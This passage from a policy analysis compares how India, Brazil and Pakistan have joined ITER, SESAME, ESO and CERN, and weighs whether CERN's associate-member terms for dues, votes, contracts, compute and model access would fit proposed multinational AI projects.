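The decisions that need unanimity include the total budget and any change in how the members divide the costs. On other matters, such as the annual budget, the members vote only if they cannot reach consensus, with votes weighted by their contributions. If the weights matched the construction shares exactly, India would have about 9% of the votes and Europe 45%. India would lose many of these votes, but the other members could not replace the director-general or admit Pakistan without India's agreement.

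India also has the same rights as the other members to what the project produces. When a member or the ITER Organization invents something during the work, it must give the others a free and irrevocable licence for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them licence terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. These rights continue even if a country leaves.

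Members have less access to trade secrets that a firm already had. If a firm builds confidential know-how into a component, ITER can use that know-how to run and repair the reactor. But the supplying country only has to make its "best efforts" to license the know-how to other members for their own research programmes, or to sell them the same part. The treaty also does not oblige any member to transfer technology against its own export laws.

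### Parts on time, cash late

India must supply ITER with nine packages of components, according to the India Science, Technology and Innovation portal's *Mega Science Projects & Facilities*. In an interview carried by Asian Lite (2021), Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, said that by June 2021 India had delivered all the elements of the cryostat (the vacuum chamber that encloses the reactor) and all the components of the secondary cooling water system. He said the pipes for the cryogenic system were about 95% complete.

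Bigot's main concern was India's yearly cash contribution, which ITER needs for work on the components once they reach the site. IANS reported the complaint in *India not fulfilling in-cash contribution for ITER fusion reactor* (2021). The following year, an Indian member of parliament asked whether the country had been withholding cash since 2017 and now owed more than 10 billion rupees. The Department of Atomic Energy's reply, *Status of ITER Project* (2022), lists the payments but neither confirms nor denies the debt. India paid no cash in the financial year 2017–18. Over the next four years, it paid 971 million, 465 million, 1.8 billion and 2.5 billion rupees.

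Over the same five years, the government granted 26.8 billion rupees to ITER-India, the agency responsible for India's contribution, nearly five times the cash it paid to ITER. Parts are probably easier to fund because the money goes to Indian manufacturers, including many small firms, while cash leaves the country. Manufacturers can also win further work from the project. For example, the ITER Organization gave the Indian engineering company Larsen & Toubro a contract to align and weld ports on the reactor's vacuum vessel.

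About 180 Indians were working at the ITER site in April 2022. Only about 22 were regular staff, and around 150 were project associates, many sent by Indian companies. Even so, CERN had far fewer Indians on its payroll at the end of 2019.

The ITER treaty has no article on suspending or expelling a member, so it does not provide for India to lose its vote if it fails to pay its cash contributions. At CERN, Brazil would automatically lose its rights for the same failure. Russia also benefits, because the treaty gives ITER's other members no procedure for removing it, whereas CERN could end its cooperation with Russia.

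ITER supports the idea that a country can gain equal status by contributing components, but equal status is still expensive. India's grant to ITER-India in 2021–22 was 6.2 billion rupees (roughly US$80 million at the time), about four times what India pays CERN in 2026. India also joined the talks in December 2005, before the seven parties had signed the treaty, so it could help settle the terms. A country that applied now would need every member's approval, and ITER's Council would set the conditions.

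### Pakistan at SESAME

SESAME is a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for studying materials and living tissue. Its founding members were Bahrain, Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey, according to Physics World's *Uncertainty hits SESAME project*. Several of these governments do not recognise one another, and none of the members is a large, rich state like Germany.

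The project began in the late 1990s with a plan to move a disused German synchrotron to Jordan. The members later chose a more powerful machine (2.5 GeV instead of 1 GeV) and had trouble paying for it, as *Middle East's synchrotron runs short of funds* reported.

SESAME members' regular dues covered only the laboratory's running costs. In Physics Today's *Progress and problems with Middle East light source*, Herwig Schopper, president of SESAME's council, put the annual budget at about $1 million, rising to $4.5 million once the machine started up. The higher figure averages only $500,000 a year for each of nine members. Money to build the machine had to come from gifts and special contributions, which no member was required to make.

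By 2011 SESAME was $35 million short. At a meeting that May, Iran, Israel and Jordan each promised $1 million a year for five years. The pledges depended on one more member matching them that year and at least one more doing so later, according to Physics Today's *Open SESAME new money may complete the Middle East light source* (2011). Five members paying $5 million each would have supplied $25 million. The American Physical Society reported that Pakistan had promised $5 million and the Palestinian Authority $2 million.

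Much of this money did not arrive as planned. Technology Times (2016) named only Israel, Jordan and Turkey as members that had made special contributions by August 2016. Iran was due to contribute too, now that other countries had lifted sanctions on it. Pakistan was not listed, so it had apparently not paid its $5 million. SESAME had been due to start up in 2015, but its infrared beamline was still not installed in 2016.

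Outsiders supplied much of the equipment that the members could not. Germany donated the old synchrotron, which engineers converted into the new machine's injector. The European Commission paid for the main ring's magnets and power supplies through a project that CERN coordinated, and Italy provided the accelerating structures.

SESAME's main problem was a lack of rich members. Its members had also chosen a more expensive machine, sanctions held up Iran's money, and the uprisings of 2011 made it harder for governments in the region to guarantee funds. Equal membership is at most part of the explanation, since giving Pakistan a lower rank would not have raised any money. CERN has several rich members, so it can afford to charge Pakistan very little.

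Pakistan's record also suggests that the type of commitment matters. Its SESAME pledge, a promise made at a meeting, would have cost $1 million a year if spread over five years like the others. It now pays CERN about CHF 2 million a year under a treaty obligation, and can lose its rights if it does not pay. If a joint facility relies on voluntary contributions for construction, some will probably come late or not at all.

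### Brazil at the European Southern Observatory

Brazil signed an agreement to join the European Southern Observatory (ESO) on 29 December 2010 and was to become its first member from outside Europe, according to ESO's *Brazil to Join the European Southern Observatory* (2010). ESO wanted Brazil's money for the Extremely Large Telescope.

The full price of Brazil's membership of the European Southern Observatory (ESO) was about €270 million over ten years. This included a €130 million accession fee, according to Reuters' *Funding slip on world's biggest telescope*. Like CERN, ESO bases its dues on the size of a country's economy, so Brazil faced the same problem that full membership of CERN would bring. João Steiner, an astronomer at the University of São Paulo, complained to Nature that Brazil would pay about as much as Italy or the United Kingdom although it had fewer astronomers (Garcia,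 2013, *Brazil Delays Stargazing Pact*).

Brazil got much of the benefit of joining the European Southern Observatory (ESO) before ratifying its accession agreement. Its astronomers could apply for telescope time on the same basis as those from member states, and its firms could bid for contracts that ESO would award after ratification. In return, the government paid only about €4 million a year. Jorge Meléndez of the University of São Paulo used two nights on ESO's Very Large Telescope to find an older star almost identical to the Sun, and ESO gave him 88 more nights on another telescope. Brazil's astronomical society estimated that around 300 Brazilian researchers were collecting data at ESO by 2018.

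This access helped Brazilian science, but it may have weakened the case for ratifying. The finance ministry had little reason to hurry, since delay saved more than €20 million a year and astronomers could keep working.

The agreement also lacked a strong supporter in government. The minister who signed it left office days later, and the government did not send it to Congress until February 2013. The science ministry said the dues would take 12% of its general funding unless Congress found new money. The minister blamed the delay on divisions among astronomers, although 75% of the 180 who answered a 2010 poll had supported the agreement and 8% had opposed it.

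Brazil's Congress approved the agreement to join the European Southern Observatory (ESO) on 14 May 2015, but neither President Dilma Rousseff nor her successor, Michel Temer, signed it. The science ministry changed heads six times in seven years, and the government was cutting spending, according to Physics World's *Brazil suspended from European Southern Observatory* (2018). On 7 March 2018, with the agreement still unsigned, ESO's council suspended the process and ended Brazil's interim access from 1 April. The council said Brazil could still join later, perhaps on renegotiated terms, and ESO (2018) described the agreement as still valid.

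The delay also hurt ESO, which had to split the giant telescope into two phases so that it could start building without Brazil's money. The first phase covered 90% of the project, and Poland's entry helped pay for it, as ESO's director-general explained in *Reaching New Heights in Astronomy* (de Zeeuw 2017). CERN took a smaller risk with Brazil because it did not need an associate's dues to build anything.

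### Was the price the reason?

Brazil failed to join ESO at full price and later joined CERN at a tenth of the full price. Full membership of CERN would cost Brazil far more than ESO membership would have. Even with the discount, the gap between the two bills was smaller than these terms suggest, so the discount may not explain why Brazil joined only CERN. ESO would have cost about €27 million a year on average, roughly two and a half times the CHF 10.4 million that CERN charged Brazil for 2024.

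Brazil's application to CERN, the cheaper option, also took a long time to succeed. It made no progress between 2013 and 2019, and for most of those years the ESO agreement was waiting for Congress or the president. The same governments failed to complete either one. Recession, spending cuts and political turmoil could explain both delays, even if price played no part.

Later events fit the price explanation better. Brazil signed the CERN agreement in 2022 under Jair Bolsonaro and completed its entry in 2024 under Lula, Bolsonaro's main political opponent. Lula's earlier government had signed the more expensive ESO agreement and Congress had already approved it, but neither president revived it, and Brazil still has not joined ESO.

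By then, though, ESO might have wanted new terms, and it had already placed major contracts for the giant telescope, so Brazilian industry had less to gain. Astronomers also had alternatives, since Brazil already had shares in the Gemini and SOAR telescopes and São Paulo's research foundation had secured time on the planned Giant Magellan Telescope, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Reduced access to ESO telescopes* (2018). Particle physicists had no substitute for the LHC, but they could use it without Brazil becoming an associate member of CERN.

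Australia is a clearer test case because it faced both a reduced price and a full price at the same observatory, ESO. In 2017–18 it began a ten-year partnership with ESO for A$129.2 million. The partnership covered the La Silla and Paranal telescopes but excluded ESO's most powerful new facilities. Australia joined specifically to test the benefits before deciding on full membership.

Full membership of the European Southern Observatory would have cost Australia about A$580 million over the first ten years. Officials advised against it in January 2026, in a brief released with the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Response to European Organisation for Astronomical Research in the Southern Hemisphere* (2026). They expected membership at least to pay for itself but thought other science would bring a much better return. They also noted that Australia had already committed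 over A$1 billion to a radio telescope project. The government declined to join, although full membership was a key recommendation of Australia's ten-year plan for astronomy, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *As the world looks up, Australia looks away*.

Australia accepted a reduced-price partnership with ESO but then refused to pay for full membership, even though it is much richer per person than Brazil and its astronomers were united and well organised. This makes it more likely that price was a real obstacle for Brazil, though probably not the only one. It also counts against CERN's hope in 2010 that a cheaper status would lead countries to full membership. Australia's partnership is for a fixed term, and its astronomers will lose direct access to ESO when it ends in 2027, whereas CERN's associates can stay at the lower price for as long as they keep to the terms.

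## Who could join the joint AI projects now proposed, and on what terms?

India, Brazil and Pakistan could probably join some of the joint AI projects now proposed, but mostly in a lower tier. No proposal that lists its founders includes any of the three among them. One European blueprint offers a partial membership that it compares to CERN's associate status. A plan for a US-led project would give even non-members a small share of the profits. Nearly all of these projects are still only proposals. The European Commission has started what it treats as its "CERN for AI", but so far this mainly funds research and links existing laboratories.

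### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase for at least four different things:

- an open research institute, where scientists study AI and share their results
- a shared computing facility, which gives researchers compute they could not afford themselves
- a safety laboratory, which works on understanding and controlling AI systems
- a single project to build the most capable systems, perhaps with a monopoly

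*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates the computing facility from the safety laboratory and adds a "CERN for AI for Good", which would work on problems such as clean energy and medicine. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki criticize earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on science and academia.

An open institute loses little by admitting another country because it gives its results away. A shared computer has a limited number of hours to divide among members. A project that builds the most capable models also has to protect the model weights, and each new member makes a leak more likely.

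In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026) argues for the shared facility. He wants publicly funded frontier AI with free basic access for academic researchers, who would apply for more compute. The project would build on closer ties between the EU and Canada, which has committed C$2 billion over five years to its own AI compute. He worries that scientists outside the AI companies cannot use the best tools. For example, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, with a model it had not released.

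The idea of a single project goes back at least to 2023. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), discussed more generally how international bodies could widen access to frontier AI and manage its dangers. In October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development.

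A country that joined MAGIC would give up the right to build advanced AI systems itself. CERN has never asked its members for a similar concession, and India is still free to build any accelerator. A seat without a vote would therefore be a much worse deal in MAGIC than it is at CERN.

### A European blueprint with two tiers

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of CERN's membership model. This blueprint, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes an institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The average annual cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's Member States pay each year.

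The founders would be the EU countries, the other countries of the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the models that need the most protection. Partial members would pay substantially less and could work only on less sensitive projects, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud.

Petropoulos and colleagues compare these tiers with CERN's full members, associates and Observers. The comparison is fairly loose. CERN limits Brazil's say in decisions and its share of jobs and contracts, but Brazilian physicists work on the same experiments as German ones. The European project, by contrast, would withhold its most capable technology.

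Applicants might also have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. CERN sets no such standards for associate members. India and Brazil would probably meet the political standards more easily than Pakistan, but a lot would depend on who judged them.

On the other hand, one hostile government probably could not keep Pakistan out, though it could at CERN. Each applicant would have a "champion", an existing member that acts as its main contact, and the members would then vote. Decisions on expansion policy could need supermajorities of both the full members and the founders. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

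Universities and businesses from non-member countries could still join particular programmes under strict security rules. This would help Indian researchers but weaken their government's reason to pay, much as the cooperation agreement with CERN did in Brazil.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under EU law, partly because international organisations usually take years to establish. That seems sensible, given how long Brazil took to ratify its agreement with CERN. Their chapter on membership does not name India, Brazil or Pakistan.

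### What the European Commission has started

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. The Commission intends to keep that promise through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. It launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025).

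RAISE is a "virtual institute" with no central laboratory. It funds networks of researchers and gives them access to the EU's existing computing power and data. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) puts the pilot's budget at €108 million. That is less than half a percent of what Petropoulos and colleagues want to spend.

EU research programmes fund RAISE, and the Commission plans to give EU governments, scientists and companies a role in governing it. Countries associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, can take part in working-level coordination. A country outside the EU can pay to become associated, as Canada did with a contribution of €99.3 million. Countries do not join RAISE in the way they join CERN, but Horizon Europe association is the closest equivalent to CERN's associate status.

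The Commission offers other countries joint projects and training through its existing talks on research policy. It wants to work with "trusted partners" and prevent unwanted technology transfers. Its plans for international cooperation do not name India, Brazil or Pakistan. The Commission wants a consortium of leading European AI institutions for the part of the pilot that studies AI itself, according to CORDIS's *Apply AI*.

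RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was seeking scientists for its advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). The Commission plans to develop RAISE further with member states and companies from 2028.

Critics in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* want a single pan-European research centre instead of RAISE. They have a point, since RAISE lacks the shared machine and the council of governments that define CERN. But the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the European blueprint, argues in *RAISE the bar* that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of the larger institution.

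### Proposals for middle powers

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. The US later lifted the restriction, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on American decisions for access to frontier AI.

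Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) had already proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that such countries build their own models together. They call them "bridge powers", meaning countries that have significant talent, data and compute but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. They roughly project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion.

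The memo by Abecassis and colleagues leaves the list of members open. Countries could take part at several levels, from founding member to research partner. They could contribute money, compute, data or talent, and would receive licences and access in proportion to their contribution. The memo cites CERN's proportional dues as a precedent, but they are a precedent only for the contributions, because CERN does not ration physics data according to what a country pays.

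The founders would also decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. A country that joined later would have to accept that decision, which might matter more to it than a vote on the budget.

India fits the description of a bridge power fairly well. Contributing partly in talent or data might suit it, since at ITER it has found parts easier to supply than cash. K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, is one of the memo's 29 authors, but the memo is not Indian policy. Brazil might join as a research partner. Pakistan would probably have more trouble showing that it has enough to contribute.

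Other proposals are modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built by pooling money and talent. Taipei Times (2025) published a plan for an "Airbus for AI", and Public AI's *Airbus for AI* makes a similar case. Governments and companies would together create a frontier laboratory and release its basic models as open source. Indian firms could use those models whether or not India joined, so if it did join, the government would be paying mainly for influence and a share of the work.

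Middle powers also have options besides pooling. Chatham House describes one in which a country commits fully to the American or Chinese system in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies, alongside an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan never signed the original treaty, so they may not welcome one modelled on it.

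Winter-Levy thinks that controlling a scarce part of the AI supply chain would help a country in almost every future. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that chip factories cannot do without. India, Brazil and Pakistan have nothing comparable to bargain with, which makes pooling more attractive to them but gives potential partners less reason to offer them good terms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more optimistic about what such countries can achieve together, but accepts that none of them alone can match the United States or China.

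### Votes that follow the money

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, suggests an alternative to CERN's rule of one vote per member. Intelsat, an international organisation, set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. Its members invested capital, earned a return on it and voted in proportion to their use of the system.

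At first, Intelsat estimated each country's use from its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. The first agreement, in 1964, limited new members' combined votes to 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

The United States still needed some support, because fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then go ahead even if every European member objected.

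The US government kept developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country and thought it could easily persuade them to accept its terms later. But to get a quick deal, it had to promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. A joint AI project could make a similar promise to countries that aren't founders.

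MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would divide ownership as follows:

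- The United States would hold 52%.
- The eight other founders would hold 15% between them.
- Other countries and companies could buy 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes.
- The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which means those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member.

Countries would share half of that last 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would receive about 1% of the project, and Brazil and Pakistan about 0.2% each. These shares could be worth a great deal if AGI is as valuable as MacAskill expects, and the three governments would not have to pay for them. But other countries would vote on whether the three were still in good standing.

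The free share would probably not bring a vote, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. India could buy that influence. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. If votes match ownership, the nine founders would have a combined 67%, barely enough. If India owned 5%, its votes could make up for those of founders that disagreed with the United States.

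In MacAskill's summary of the plan, using this power would also require two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The founders would also keep control of the model weights. Each would hold an encrypted part, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the whole. Forethought describes the general aim as letting the United States run the project day to day, while other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions.

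MacAskill admits that this founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks nothing broader may be feasible. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out, however, that an international project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy if its members were accountable democracies from all regions. That is a good argument for offering India and Brazil more than a free share.

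Some researchers would begin with limits on AI instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its governing council. Other states with significant power over AI development might join the council later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global AI project as one way to move on from such limits. India, Brazil and Pakistan would risk accepting the limits years before anyone settled their place in the project.

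### What a country outside the founding group would get

The table compares the terms for countries that are not founders or full members.

| Status | Payment | Vote | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial member of the European blueprint | Less than full members | None | Less sensitive research and cloud products |
| Outside partner of RAISE | Agreed by project | None | Joint research and training |
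| Research partner of the bridge powers | Money, compute, data or talent | Not settled | In proportion to its contribution |
| Later member of the Intelsat-style project | Price of its stake | In proportion to its stake | Models and advanced chips |
| Non-member in good standing with that project | None | Probably none | Cheap but restricted online use of models |

Partial membership under the European blueprint is the closest to CERN's associate status, since a country would pay less for a lower rank. The last offer is arguably the most generous to a poor country. Pakistan would get some access and a share of the profits without paying, as long as it did not try to build frontier models itself, which it is unlikely to do soon. India would give up more by accepting that condition.

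None of these proposals comes from the Indian, Brazilian or Pakistani government. India has been trying to develop its own AI, and in 2026 it hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, which Brazil's President Lula attended. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not rely on the United States or China. If that is right, India might find a lower tier of membership useful as one source of models among several. It would be a poor substitute for India's own programme, because full members could still withhold the best systems.

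### Is CERN the wrong model?

MacAskill and Hadshar object that CERN does pure science, while people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat sold a service, and its members had to agree on how to share the income. Governments would have to do the same with a profitable AI system, and CERN's rules offer little help. Intelsat is also an imperfect guide. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI will matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which would make governments less willing to share it.

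Other critics doubt that an organisation like CERN could move fast enough. Abecassis and colleagues warn against the slow search for consensus that has held back some international projects. Petropoulos and colleagues use CERN's name but reject its research structure in favour of the approach of ARPA, the American defence research agency, where programme directors have wide freedom to choose and fund projects.

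Secrecy is a bigger problem. CERN has to share its results, but Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier AI companies rely mostly on trade secrets. A joint project that published everything would give its work to competitors and, if the models were dangerous, to criminals as well.

A single project might also put too much power in one place. *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* rates a "CERN for AGI" high on concentration of power and an Intelsat-style project medium. It also expects the leading AI companies to resist both. These ratings are informal judgements, but the worry about resistance is reasonable. A joint AI project would have to either win over the leading companies or catch up with them, whereas CERN's founders did not have to persuade private firms to hand over the world's most advanced accelerators.

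These objections apply mainly to a project that builds the most capable systems. An open research institute or a safety laboratory could publish most of its work, as CERN does, and would have much less to keep secret from a new member. A shared computing facility for scientists falls in between, because it could share its results freely but would have to limit who used the machines and the models on them.

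## Would CERN's associate status work in a joint AI project?

Associate status would work fairly well in a project that does open AI research, but a project that builds the most capable systems would need to change most of the terms. Even a tenth of full dues might be too much for Brazil and Pakistan. A limit on compute would make more sense than CERN's limit on contracts, because the three countries produce little of what an AI project buys. A seat without a vote would be a poor bargain unless it came with guaranteed access to the models.

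### What a tenth of the dues would cost

Suppose the full members of a joint AI project together pay $10 billion a year, close to the yearly cost of the European blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues. On CERN's 2026 scale of contributions, India's dues equal 1.53% of what the Member States pay, Brazil's 0.89% and Pakistan's 0.16%. The table applies the same ratios to the AI project.

| Country | Yearly dues as an associate | Yearly dues as a full member |
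|---|---|---|
| India | $153 million | $1.5 billion |
| Brazil | $89 million | $890 million |
| Pakistan | $16 million | $160 million |

This assumes that the full members' combined economies are about as large as those of CERN's 25 members, that associates pay exactly 10%, and that their payments are added to the $10 billion. If the United States joined as a full member, the full members' combined income would roughly double, and Pakistan, India and Brazil would each pay roughly half as much.

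These sums are tiny beside what technology companies spend. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the capital spending of five American technology companies at up to $828 billion for 2026. Amazon's share is $220 billion, and SpaceX's, the smallest of the five, is up to $88 billion. At the upper figure, the five would spend $10 billion every four and a half days, and the equivalent of the three countries' combined dues in less than three hours.

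But the bills are large compared with what the three countries have paid for science abroad. Brazil would owe nearly three times the yearly cost of joining the European Southern Observatory, and it never managed to ratify its agreement to join. In one year, Pakistan would owe more than three times its whole pledge to SESAME, which it apparently did not pay. India would owe about twice what it granted its ITER agency in 2021–22, so it could probably afford to join.

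A smaller project would be much easier to afford. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory for open research. It will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from companies such as Schwarz Digits and AMD, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). If a similar laboratory spent €200 million a year and used CERN's ratios, India would pay about €3 million a year and Pakistan about €330,000.

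The full members might also object that India, given unlimited access at discounted associate rates, could become the heaviest user of the models while paying 1.5% of the cost. Few people in India use CERN, but almost anyone can use an AI model, and India has more than twice as many people as all of CERN's Member States combined.

The project could deal with this by metering use. An associate's dues would buy a fixed amount of access each year, and the country would pay the normal price for anything beyond it. The project could also share any profits in proportion to dues, so a country paying a tenth of full dues would get a tenth of a full member's share. The discount would then make joining cheaper without making the full members subsidise India's use of AI.

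### Contracts or compute?

At CERN, an associate's contracts and jobs can be worth up to the amount it pays in dues. In an AI project, most of the money would go on things that India, Brazil and Pakistan do not make. Data centres alone account for most of the European blueprint's budget. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

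If three-quarters of the $10 billion a year went on data centres and chips, $2.5 billion would be left for everything else. India would have to win about 6% of that to reach its ceiling, compared with the 0.2% of CERN's orders it has won since 1999. It would probably do better in AI than in physics, because Indian firms are strong in software and could test models in Indian languages. Brazil has plenty of hydroelectric power and might want to host a data centre, but Forethought's draft treaty would rule that out by putting half of the project's compute in the United States and the other half in the other founding countries.

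Governments have graded industrial return in a sensitive technology before, in the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Belfield explains that the partner countries were divided into three tiers, which reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for subcontracts, and how soon it got its aircraft. But the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

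Compute might be a better form of return than contracts. A country that can't make chips can still use them, and its universities would not have to win a tender first. A single contract can use up most of Pakistan's ceiling at CERN, but compute can be divided into small amounts, so Pakistan could use its full allowance.

The full members could fairly reply that they would be giving up more by sharing compute than by awarding contracts. CERN gets equipment for the money it spends with Indian firms, whereas an AI project that gives India a thousand hours on its machines gets nothing back and has less compute for its own work. An associate that got back its full dues in compute would in effect contribute nothing towards building the models.

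For this reason, the limit should be lower than the dues. If it were half the dues, and an hour on one AI processor cost the project $2, India could use about 38 million hours a year, enough to run about 4,400 processors continuously. Brazil would get 22 million hours and Pakistan 4 million. For comparison, the countries behind EFAI plan to give it 100 million processor hours a year.

India could also rent processors from a cloud company, so the offer has to include something it can't easily buy, such as a guaranteed supply when chips are scarce or permission to run the project's own models on the machines. Associates could contribute compute as well as money, as EFAI's members plan to do. A country that has trouble sending cash abroad, as India had at ITER, might find it easier to offer time on machines at home.

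### Would a seat without a vote be enough?

When an associate loses an argument at CERN, it may have to pay more or accept a programme it would not have chosen. A joint AI project, however, would make decisions that affect people everywhere. Forethought's draft treaty lists the major ones, including which company builds the models, what limits to set on their behaviour, and when to release them. A careless release could harm Brazil even if it had argued against it.

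The best defence of CERN's arrangement is that a vote would hardly help associates. If votes were proportional to dues, India would have about 1.5% of them. CERN's rule is also generous in one way, because an associate gets its seat however little it pays. Under Forethought's plan, only countries that supply more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. If countries contributed in the same proportions as at CERN, India would just qualify and Brazil and Pakistan would not. If American money doubled the budget, India would probably fall below the threshold too.

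Close allies might not get a vote either. Belfield expects a US-led project to notify and consult them, and the US government to make the final decisions. But the project would have to keep most of them reasonably content, because they could leave and because they supply things it needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Canadian researchers.

India, Brazil and Pakistan have much less to withhold. If all three left, the project in the example would lose about $259 million, or 2.6% of what the full members pay. Being consulted is less useful to a country whose departure would do little harm. This seems to justify giving associates specific rights, which they could rely on even when the full members are not interested in their opinion.

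One of an associate's rights would be to test models before release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) distinguishes institutes that ran the models themselves in joint international tests from those that worked with another institute's results. An associate should be able to run the models itself, because it may want to check for dangers that matter mainly at home, such as bad medical advice in Urdu. Companies' existing programmes for outside researchers don't offer lasting enough access for this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are both tied to particular projects, and none of the programmes the paper covers renews automatically.

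Associates could also nominate experts. Petropoulos and colleagues want two independent boards, one to keep the institution to its mission and the other to oversee the scaling and release of models. CERN already appoints scientists from outside its membership to its Scientific Policy Committee, so an Indian or Brazilian expert could sit on such a board without their government having a vote.

An associate's share of the gains needs firmer protection, because the associate could lose it in a later renegotiation. Forethought's draft is an interim arrangement, and countries would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the project might be worth far more, and the full members would have a strong reason to keep more of the gains. An associate's agreement should therefore bar any reduction of its share without its consent.

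Petropoulos and colleagues also propose rules that would automatically change the project's governance once its models passed certain levels of capability. The changes could include extra oversight, wider security clearances or more centralised control. Depending on how the members wrote them, these rules could bring associates into decisions as the models became more capable, or shut them out. CERN excludes associates from closed sessions, and an AI project that copied this would probably discuss its most serious safety incidents without them.

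### Which results could the project share?

CERN has to publish its results, so associate members lose nothing scientifically by ranking below full members. An AI project could not publish its model weights in the same way, because anyone who obtained them could run the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The project would have to decide separately whether to give associates each form of access.

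| Form of access | What an associate could do | Main danger | Could the project withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Study it and build on it | Rivals use the methods | No |
| Use through an interface | Ask the model questions and build services on it | Hacking and other misuse, which the project can monitor | Yes |
| Compute time | Train and test its own models | Secret training of a dangerous model | Yes, but the country keeps what it has trained |
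| Model weights | Run and alter the model itself | Theft, or removal of the safeguards | No |

The last column is probably the best guide to what associates should get. A project can take a chance on a country if it can correct the mistake later. It could let Pakistan use a model through an interface, watch for misuse, and widen or narrow access, but it would not have that control if it shared the model's weights. AI companies have had weak security even without foreign partners. In 2024, Belfield judged that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and its own staff from stealing the weights.

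Research on making AI safe could be fully open, since every country gains if others' models are safer. Deciding whether to publish research that mainly makes models more capable is harder, because it would help Indian scientists but also any government or company trying to overtake the project. EFAI intends to base its work on open science, so CERN's approach would suit it much better than it would suit a frontier project.

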